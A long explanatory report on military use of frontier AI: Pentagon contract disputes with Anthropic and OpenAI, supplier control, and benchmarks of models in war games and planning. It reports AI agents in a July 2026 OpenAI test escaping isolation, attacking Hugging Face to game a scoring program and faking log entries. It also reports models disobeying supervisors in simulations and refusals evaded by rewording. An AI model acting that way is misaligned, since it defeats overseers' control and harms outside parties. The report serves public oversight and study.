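OpenAI presents its security-cleared engineers as another safeguard. The contract allows them to work beside the users, where they could notice misuse that no one at headquarters would see. They would also be under pressure to make the system work, and it is not clear what they may report or to whom. The "System Oversight" section may well cover this, but the government blacked out all of it.

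The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" concerns an earlier document, amendment P00003. Its text defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases" with such rates. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this language, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract omits it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. On 6 February, both sides signed a separate paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003, but this does not establish which wording they agreed to.

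OpenAI's denial is specific enough to be credible, and publishing the signed page would show whether it is true. But the denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Removing the phrase does not mean that the Pentagon's versions of OpenAI's models refuse as often as the public ones. Claude Gov shows that a laboratory can reduce refusals for government users while keeping contractual limits. The redactions in the 27 February amendment hide what OpenAI agreed to.

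Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that answers nearly every question about intercepted messages or air strikes but still refuses to help make a biological weapon.

### How each kind of limit works and fails

| Limit | How it works | How it fails | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
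| Contract term | The two sides agree what the customer may do | The supplier cannot see a breach, or the wording only repeats the law | Survives on paper |
| Usage policy | The customer or contractor accepts the supplier's standing rules | As above, and a powerful customer can demand different rules | Survives on paper if the contract keeps it |
| Trained refusal | Training makes the model decline some requests | Users reword or split a request, or the model declines legitimate work | Survives, because it is part of the weights |
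| Filter on queries | A separate program checks prompts or answers and can block them | It misses disguised requests, and its operator can turn it off | Depends on who runs it |
| Withdrawal | The supplier ends the service or withholds the next version | The customer has its own copy or another supplier | Works at once only if the supplier controls the servers |

A trained refusal is the only one of these controls that reliably keeps working when the supplier loses all access. It suits some limits much better than others. A model can often recognise a request for help with a nerve agent from the words alone, but whether a request breaks either of Anthropic's two limits depends mostly on facts outside the prompt.

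An analyst who asks Claude to summarise one person's phone records may have a warrant for that person or may be working through a list of a million people, and the request looks the same in both cases. A request to label a vehicle in a picture also looks the same whether the label goes to an officer or directly to a missile. Training Claude to refuse all such requests would make it useless for ordinary intelligence work, so a laboratory that wants to enforce these limits needs information about how the customer uses the answers.

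A filter could help detect surveillance if it counted requests across many users. Anthropic can't use Claude Gov's monitor for this because it never sees the monitor's scores. OpenAI says it can use its classifiers to verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. This claim is more believable for a single obvious request than for a surveillance programme spread over thousands of ordinary-looking requests, or for a weapon that receives the model's output through other software. The logs that Palantir describes could reveal such patterns, but they are on the customer's side of the system.

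A supplier's threat to withdraw is strong only when the customer has no alternative. Anthropic could not turn off its deployed models, and the Pentagon had several replacements. The government may also try to stop a supplier from leaving. Hegseth threatened to do this using the Defense Production Act, and Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

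### The presidential memorandum of 5 June

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy for the defence and intelligence agencies. These agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up these requirements as no "kill switches".

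As written, the approval requirement may apply only to changes, in which case a supplier would have no approved way to disable a system. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) instead describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". The difference would matter if a laboratory found a dangerous fault in a model already in use and wanted to shut it down quickly.

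The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, regardless of its intent. Claude's deployment on classified networks already complied, since Anthropic could not access the running model. OpenAI's arrangement fits less easily, because a company that hosts a model, runs the filters and decides when to update them has some ability to prevent the model's use. OpenAI could comply by getting approval for each important change, but it would then lose the "full discretion" over its safety software that it announced in February. No public document shows how the two sides have resolved this.

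NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or explicitly forbid usage policies, so a written limit that the supplier cannot enforce technically could be consistent with it. But Hegseth's January order excludes such limits from Pentagon contracts.

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The requirement also covers subcontractors, such as Anthropic when it worked through Palantir. It is unclear whether one long refusal to accept a contract term counts as a repeated pattern.

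An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year when national security requires it, for purposes such as operational needs, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. The agency head must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress or the public. Breaking Defense interprets the waiver as the way the NSA can keep using Mythos, even though the rule seems aimed at Anthropic.

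The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it gives nobody a right to enforce this in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. That is harsh, since the memorandum does hold commanders responsible for following the law, but the prohibition adds little to existing law. The memorandum also orders a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. A supplier's limit that only repeats Pentagon policy can therefore change whenever the policy does.

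### The case for the government

Elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for decisions about war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

There are also good practical reasons for this. A supplier rarely knows the secret facts behind an operation. If each laboratory wrote its own rules, a commander could breach one supplier's contract by asking its model a question that another supplier allowed. Companies could also set limits that reflect different politics. Many people who admire Anthropic's stand would object if a company barred the military from using its model to defend a particular ally.

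Some critics of military AI share this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying to let private corporations make decisions in warfare that are the state's obligation, including decisions about safeguards.

But this argument supports letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows and Anthropic offered to make easier. It doesn't justify punishing the company for refusing. Thayer (2026) comes closest to justifying that, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that missions depend on. That is a fair reason to remove Claude from military systems and to stop contractors from using it in those systems, but not to tell contractors to stop buying it for unrelated civilian work.

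The democratic argument also supports laws more strongly than it supports "any lawful use". In day-to-day operations, the executive branch's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, so voters and Congress might not know how they have interpreted a rule. A statute on AI surveillance would bind every supplier and agency, and a later Congress could change it.

### The case for the supplier

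Amodei argues that the law may permit surveillance that used to be impractical. An agency can lawfully hold millions of separate records about people's movements, purchases and contacts, but in the past it could not pay enough staff to read them all. Cheap models remove that constraint without any change in the law. A company that foresees this has a reasonable case for refusing to help until legislators have considered it.

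The argument about autonomous weapons depends more on technical knowledge. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its proposals were based on what it knew about Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A laboratory has tested its model in far more situations than a customer can, and a user who sees a hundred good answers may not realise how badly the next one could fail. If a manufacturer says its product is not safe for a purpose, the buyer should at least take the warning seriously.

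If a supplier limits military use because its model is unreliable, the limit should end when the model becomes reliable enough, and the Pentagon can test that for itself. The supplier could also give the Pentagon its test results and let officials decide, which would share the company's knowledge without giving it a veto. That would work only if the Pentagon tested thoroughly and took poor results seriously, but it recently cut the office that checks new equipment by half.

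The objection to mass surveillance is moral and political, and better technology does not answer it, because a model that watched everyone accurately would make the problem worse. Anthropic's expertise in its own models gives it little special authority on such questions, beyond knowing what the models make possible. Like any company, it may still refuse to take part, but its refusal protects the public only while the government cannot get a similar model elsewhere, and the Pentagon could.

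## How reliable are frontier models in military and strategic tasks?

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare partly on the grounds that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably. Outsiders cannot test Claude Gov or the models inside Maven, so most public evidence about reliability comes from commercial versions. Researchers have tested these on simulated crises, planning exercises and questions about the law of war, but government versions may perform better or worse.

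### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

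On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change.

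At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with all-out nuclear war |
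|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. In both of its all-out wars, the model had chosen an extreme action short of all-out war, and the accident rule raised that choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. Its win rate against the other two models rose from zero to 75%. A tester who had tried only the open-ended scenarios would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effects of other details in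 those scenarios.

An earlier experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found milder versions of the same problems. It simulated eight nations over 14 turns, with one model controlling all eight. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. Every model escalated at the start, even when the scenario contained no conflict, and the aggression scores the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes rose by over 50% in a single turn. Nuclear strikes were rare. They made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

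The exception was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear. This suggests that such training restrains models a good deal, which is a reason to test government variants separately. However, making a model refuse less often is a much smaller change than leaving out all of that training.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models. In that study's simulations, models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

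*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

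The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting. Payne summarises the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive", which overstates these mixed results. The models were also poor at imitating particular people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

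Payne's games had no human players. He compares the models with the historical record since 1945, in which no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use. That record is reassuring about how people behave in crises, but nobody knows how experts would play under his rules.

### What a game can show about an adviser

The model plays the head of state in Payne's game, whereas in Maven it gives text to an officer, who can ignore it. The game also pushed its players towards aggression. Some prompts warned that an opportunity might not come again, one leader had a risk-tolerant personality, and a player who gave up territory lost. A model that escalates under those conditions may just be playing its assigned role well. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would advise a planner to use nuclear weapons.

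*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, resembles advice more closely because the model recommends one action to one state. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

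Some of the gap between 1.9% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of decisions and the second is a share of games. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of decisions, independently each time, 45% of such games would include at least one use. For 95% of games to include one, the rate would have to be about 9% per decision. Payne's models were therefore more aggressive than Jensen's, but by much less than a comparison of 1.9% with 95% implies.

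For models used as advisers, the most important finding from Jensen and colleagues is that answers to the same question often changed. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once can't tell whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often.

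Officers can reduce this problem by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, but they have the least time to do so in a crisis. They are also likely to mention their deadline in the prompt, and GPT-5.2 was most aggressive in scenarios with a deadline.

### Planning and the law of war

Before military staff propose a course of action, they read orders, intelligence reports and legal documents and work out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this step, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a list of 1,257 things that a good brief should or should not contain. Another model used the list to grade the briefs the tested models wrote. On items where four trained planners had a majority view, the grading model agreed with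 it 78% of the time.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those the models had to work out by combining several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. The models were also weak at anticipating what a commander would need to know or decide next.

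About 60% of the missing points were simple omissions. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". That phrase is not false, so an officer would have to read the documents to notice that anything was missing, which would reduce the time saved by using the model.

Each brief also contained three to five errors from the experts' list, about two of them critical. A typical error was treating an unconfirmed report as fact, which is dangerous because later stages of planning build on the brief.

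Giving the models more compute for reasoning did not consistently help. When the researchers removed the 3,000-word limit on briefs, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the limit explains some of the omissions. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor with an interest in how the military buys and tests AI. But they published the documents, briefs and grades, so others can check the results.

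Tests of battlefield decisions and legal knowledge have also found weaknesses. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios drawn from wars since 1945 and found that their decisions became much worse under the constraints of real deployment, such as limited computing power, little time and incomplete intelligence. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) asked 21 commercial models 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. They found "critical gaps" and argue that ordinary safety tests miss these because those tests cover civilian risks.

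These tests are about reading and judgement, not about recognising objects in drone pictures, which is mostly the job of Maven's older software.

### How far people defer to a machine

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, responded to advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

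When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. This over-reliance on a machine is called automation bias. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they also knew more about AI, and the two groups took the test three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading because it counts people who did not change their answer. Judging by the number of trials, these seem to include people who already agreed with the advice.

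People may defer more in real targeting than the cadets did, because the cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst using Maven sees the software's label from the start. The experiment also could not measure errors in which people assume that all is well because the software failed to raise an alarm. Investigators reportedly found this kind of error after the Minab school strike. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate, so although a better model makes fewer mistakes, its users may catch a smaller share of them.

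On the other hand, targeting staff usually have more than ten seconds, and several people may look at the same target.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that software proposes targets and 1% of its proposals are wrong, a rate invented for this example. Staff have time to check 500 proposals a day, and they approve 8.3% of the wrong ones they check, which is the cadets' rate. They approve any proposals beyond the first 500 without checking them.

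| Proposals a day | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones approved after a check | Wrong ones approved unchecked | Total approved in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 15 | 15.4 |

Staff approve a wrong target every two or three days when the software proposes 500 targets a day, and more than five a day when it proposes 1,000. Doubling the proposals makes the number of approved errors 13 times as high, even though the software is no less accurate.

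The staff could instead check all 1,000 proposals by spending half as long on each. If that raised the share of errors they missed to the public's rate of 18.2%, they would approve 1.8 wrong targets a day. That is far fewer than if they left half the proposals unchecked, but more than four times the original number.

Even careful checking misses some errors when there are enough targets. Under the same assumptions, about 130 of the roughly 13,000 targets the White House counted in the Iran war would have been wrong, and staff who checked every target would have approved about 11 of the wrong ones.

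A second reviewer who also missed 8.3% of errors would cut those 11 to about one if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. But their mistakes would often be linked. If an outdated database labels a school as a barracks, everyone who consults it will confirm the label. The cadets' rate is also slightly too low for this purpose, because it leaves out those who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

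### Tired staff with poor tools

These error rates should be compared with human error rates, since the realistic alternative to a model may be an exhausted officer working through a pile of printouts. People make terrible mistakes without AI, sometimes by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

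The planning test is open to the same objection, because the researchers did not ask any human planners to write a brief, which they say takes a team a week or more. If a commander has only an hour, a model's incomplete brief may be much better than what the staff could write alone. Experienced planners also disagree about what a good brief contains, and the four who checked the grading agreed with each other only moderately.

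This objection is right about the comparison, but it doesn't show that the model performs better. The best-known evidence for Maven, from the Army's exercises in 2023 and 2024, is mainly about staffing. To show that AI reduces mistakes, the military would need to compare the same staff with and without it on cases where the right answer is known.

A lower error rate would not reduce harm to civilians if commanders struck proportionally more targets. A commander could argue that the extra strikes shorten the war, which would make the error rate per target the fairer measure.

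### Why new models are a special case

Researchers usually publish tests after the military could already have switched to a newer model. Jensen and colleagues published results for GPT-5.2 in August 2026, but OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Models in restricted release are even harder to study.

Results for an old model are also a poor guide to a new one. In the nuclear study, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in how they handled escalation. Newer models are often better on average, as GPT-6 Astra was than GPT-5.4 in the planning test, so a military that waits for years of evidence goes without those improvements. But a model with a better average can still fail in ways that earlier models didn't.

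In the planning test, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four of the five on another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message. On the other crises, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A headquarters that chose it for its general ability might discover the problem only when it had to plan for a crisis that triggered the filter.

Users also learn a model's tendencies over time, such as presenting rumours as facts, and some of that knowledge stops applying whenever the model changes. If the military replaces its models every few months, analysts will always be using one they have little experience with.

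In the meantime, users have to rely on what others tell them about a new model. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. That is sensible if the description is true, but the supplier is likely to have done much of the testing itself when a model is only weeks old.

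### The July 2026 break-in

The clearest public case of an unreleased model escaping control happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the independent evaluator's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

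Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

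About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. For a military user, this is probably the most worrying detail. The false entries were small tests and easy to notice, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program, not people. Still, an armed force that relies on logs to supervise its agents needs to keep those logs where the agents can't change them.

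The incident also weakens the assumption that copies of a model make independent errors. Hundreds of copies made the same bad decision within hours, partly because they influenced each other. Having copies check each other's work is therefore less safe than using several people or several different models.

METR's investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and could not question the main model. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information, though METR reports that no important redactions went unmentioned. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

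A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports could not easily do anything similar, because it has no hacking tools and stops after answering. The risk is much greater in offensive cyber operations, where an agent needs those tools, a connection to other people's computers and enough time to work unsupervised.

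## What power do technology figures and defence contractors gain?

A private person can shape the military use of AI by owning a system that armed forces depend on, making the software that connects a model to its users, founding or investing in arms companies, or serving as an official or officer with ties to the industry. The best-documented case concerns a satellite network, not a language model, but the network's owner also supplies a language model to the Pentagon.

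### Elon Musk and Ukraine's satellite link

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet network and owns xAI, the maker of Grok. Ukraine's army uses Starlink for everyday communication at the front. The army also guides attack drones with Starshield, a military version whose receivers are hard to jam and keep remote pilots connected. Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* calls these drones a major factor in turning the war in Ukraine's favour in 2026.

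In mid-October 2026 the receivers began losing their connection whenever they moved faster than about 160 km/h. Ukraine had to cancel some operations and found it harder to intercept Russian attack drones. Speeds returned to normal on 24 October, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in the meantime, according to a letter from two Democratic senators to Musk, sent through the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Nobody has shown how many of these attacks Ukraine would have stopped without the speed cap.

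Musk, the Pentagon and President Trump have all denied ordering the cap. Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the Pentagon had given no such directive and that Starlink could make decisions about its own terms of service. Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Anonymous officials also disagree about who gave the order. Reuters' sources traced it to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said it came from Musk, in a story that Hindustan Times ran as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*.

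Both reports could be true, since someone in the White House could have asked for the cap and Musk could have told his engineers to impose it. One of the Journal's sources said Musk had talked to several senior officials beforehand, including Trump, but others said he acted alone. The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026) reports that Trump later said he had told Musk to "put it back". This suggests Trump saw Musk as the person who could remove the cap, whoever had ordered it.

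The motive is also unclear. Trump and Musk had both criticised President Zelensky over Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for high diesel prices before the midterm elections. Starshield does not work over Russian territory, so a speed cap could not directly stop those attacks, but it may have been meant to punish Kyiv or put pressure on it. SpaceX may also have capped Starshield by mistake while enforcing the rules for commercial Starlink, though nobody involved has offered that explanation.

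Musk acknowledged a restriction on the commercial service. He wrote on 24 October that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that this "loophole was closed last week". KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026) points out that he did not say who closed it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine stop working above 70 to 90 km/h and so could not guide such drones.

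Musk's defence depends on his claim that the US government owns and controls Starshield. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, disputes this in a letter quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). He writes that Ukraine receives a service that the government buys from SpaceX and that runs over the commercial satellites, while SpaceX is still developing the separate systems that the government will own. If he is right, SpaceX operates the equipment and can technically change the service at any time, whatever the contract permits. The contract's terms are not public, and nobody has established that SpaceX broke the law, as IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) notes.

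Musk argues that he should not have this kind of power. He told a conference on 18 November that he did not want to make decisions that could cost lives and that the US government should be responsible for the use of military technology, according to UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026).

There is evidence that Musk had used this power before. In late September 2022, as Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region, he reportedly told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage there. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. Three people familiar with the order believed that Musk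 feared a Russian nuclear response. Musk had earlier written of such shutdowns, "We would never do such a thing." SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

The 2026 case remains unresolved. Zelensky reported new speed limits on 12 November, and SpaceX said nothing had changed. Interfax-Ukraine's *Комітет Сенату США вимагає зберегти для розслідувань документи щодо уповільнення Starshield* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate despite requests from senators of both parties. *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, called on 6 December for Musk and Hegseth to answer questions together.

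In *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country*, Cory Alpert (2026), a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argues that a private owner can have so much influence because modern military technology is more like a subscription than a purchase. A country that bought an aeroplane from Boeing could then use it as it liked. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Starlink service in Ukraine, yet its foreign minister could only complain about the restrictions.

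Language models can be supplied either way. The Pentagon's running copy of Claude was more like the aeroplane, because Anthropic could neither change it nor switch it off. Which arrangement applies to Grok on classified networks is not publicly known. If SpaceX hosts the model, the company could slow or change it, much as it could with Starshield, although the June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to prevent suppliers from doing that. Losing Grok would also matter less than losing Starshield, because the Pentagon has other models that do similar work.

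### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir's power comes from its position between AI models and the people who use them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wondered whether PayPal's fraud-detection software could find terrorists. He started Palantir with Alex Karp, a law school classmate who is now its chief executive. Palantir's Foundry software merges a customer's data, and its Gotham software helps military users choose targets, forces and weapons, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026).

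The quarrel with Anthropic showed how strong Palantir's position is. The Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven within months but kept Maven, and the number of Maven users doubled. A model takes in text and returns text, so a customer can swap it fairly easily. Replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the permissions and the connections to every database, and changing the working habits of more than 100,000 people. Palantir also gains from the success of other firms, such as Saildrone and Shield AI, two start-ups that sell drones to the military and rely on Palantir for key components.

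Anduril makes weapons as well as software. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded it in 2017, and its first large project was a line of surveillance towers on the Mexican border. A program called Lattice collects data from the towers' cameras and sensors, picks out people and objects, and alerts a border agent. Anduril's drones now use the same software to communicate with each other, track targets and take evasive action. Because Anduril writes its own guidance software, it depends much less on the AI laboratories than Palantir does.

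| Company | Agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Army agreement that replaced 75 separate contracts, 2025 | Up to $10 billion over ten years |
| Anduril | Army augmented-reality headsets, taken over from Microsoft | Up to $22 billion when Microsoft held it |
| Anduril | More than 300 border towers | About $861 million |
| SpaceX | Space Force deal, May 2026 | $4.16 billion |
| xAI | Prototype AI agents for the Pentagon, July 2025 | Up to $200 million |

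The figures marked "up to" are contract ceilings. According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts in the 2025 financial year and Anduril earned $912 million. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, earned $76 billion, so the two newcomers together earned about 2% as much.

They are growing much faster, however. Anduril's defence revenue rose by 143% in a typical year between 2016 and 2025, and Palantir's by 54%. They also spend more on lobbying relative to their defence revenue. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, or about $4.90 for every $1,000 of defence revenue, compared with $1.90 for Anduril and 15 cents for Lockheed. Palantir's figure is a little inflated because it includes lobbying for its civilian business.

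Toh and Ayoub argue that these companies' influence goes beyond money. The companies present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as best qualified to supply it. Toh and Ayoub think this has encouraged the government to take shortcuts in buying and testing. By contrast, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says the West has already lost its ability to deter China because of regulation and bureaucracy.

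Toh and Ayoub took their figures for the growth in revenue from procurement records, but the effect of the companies' rhetoric on that growth is a matter of interpretation. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to buy Maven, including the software's results in Army exercises.

A company that the military cannot easily replace can also charge more. US law used to require many contractors to certify their costs, so that the government could check a sole supplier's prices. Congress has raised the threshold for this rule from $100,000 per contract in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, and has exempted firms that do not normally sell to the military.

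### Founders and investors

Thiel chairs Palantir's board, and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor in Anduril. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, and Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, also invested early in Anduril. The same small group therefore helped create the two fastest-rising companies in American military AI.

Investors such as Andreessen decide which companies get early funding, help choose those companies' leaders and can promote friendly officials and politicians. This gives them influence even if they never work with an AI model themselves. Andreessen advised the second Trump administration on candidates for defence and intelligence posts. He and Lonsdale are also among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund created in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow the spread of AI. No public document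 shows Thiel, Luckey or Andreessen directing a particular military operation or deciding how an officer uses the software.

Political spending does not always get donors the result they want. Musk spent $443 million to help Republican candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to Alpert, but the Democrats won control of Congress. Himes, who is threatening SpaceX's funding, is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January.

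Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who now backs drone companies, influenced policy more openly. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to strengthen the US lead in AI. In 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law, with support from both parties. Few forms of such influence are more accountable than a commission that publishes its advice and leaves the decision to legislators. Its chairman could still benefit from the spending it recommends, which is a reason to appoint members with no financial stake in the industry.

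### Officials with shares in the industry

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, owned part of a competing laboratory when those talks began. Ethics filings described in IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* give the dates of his ownership.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael discloses a stake in xAI worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| About May 2025 | He takes charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon |
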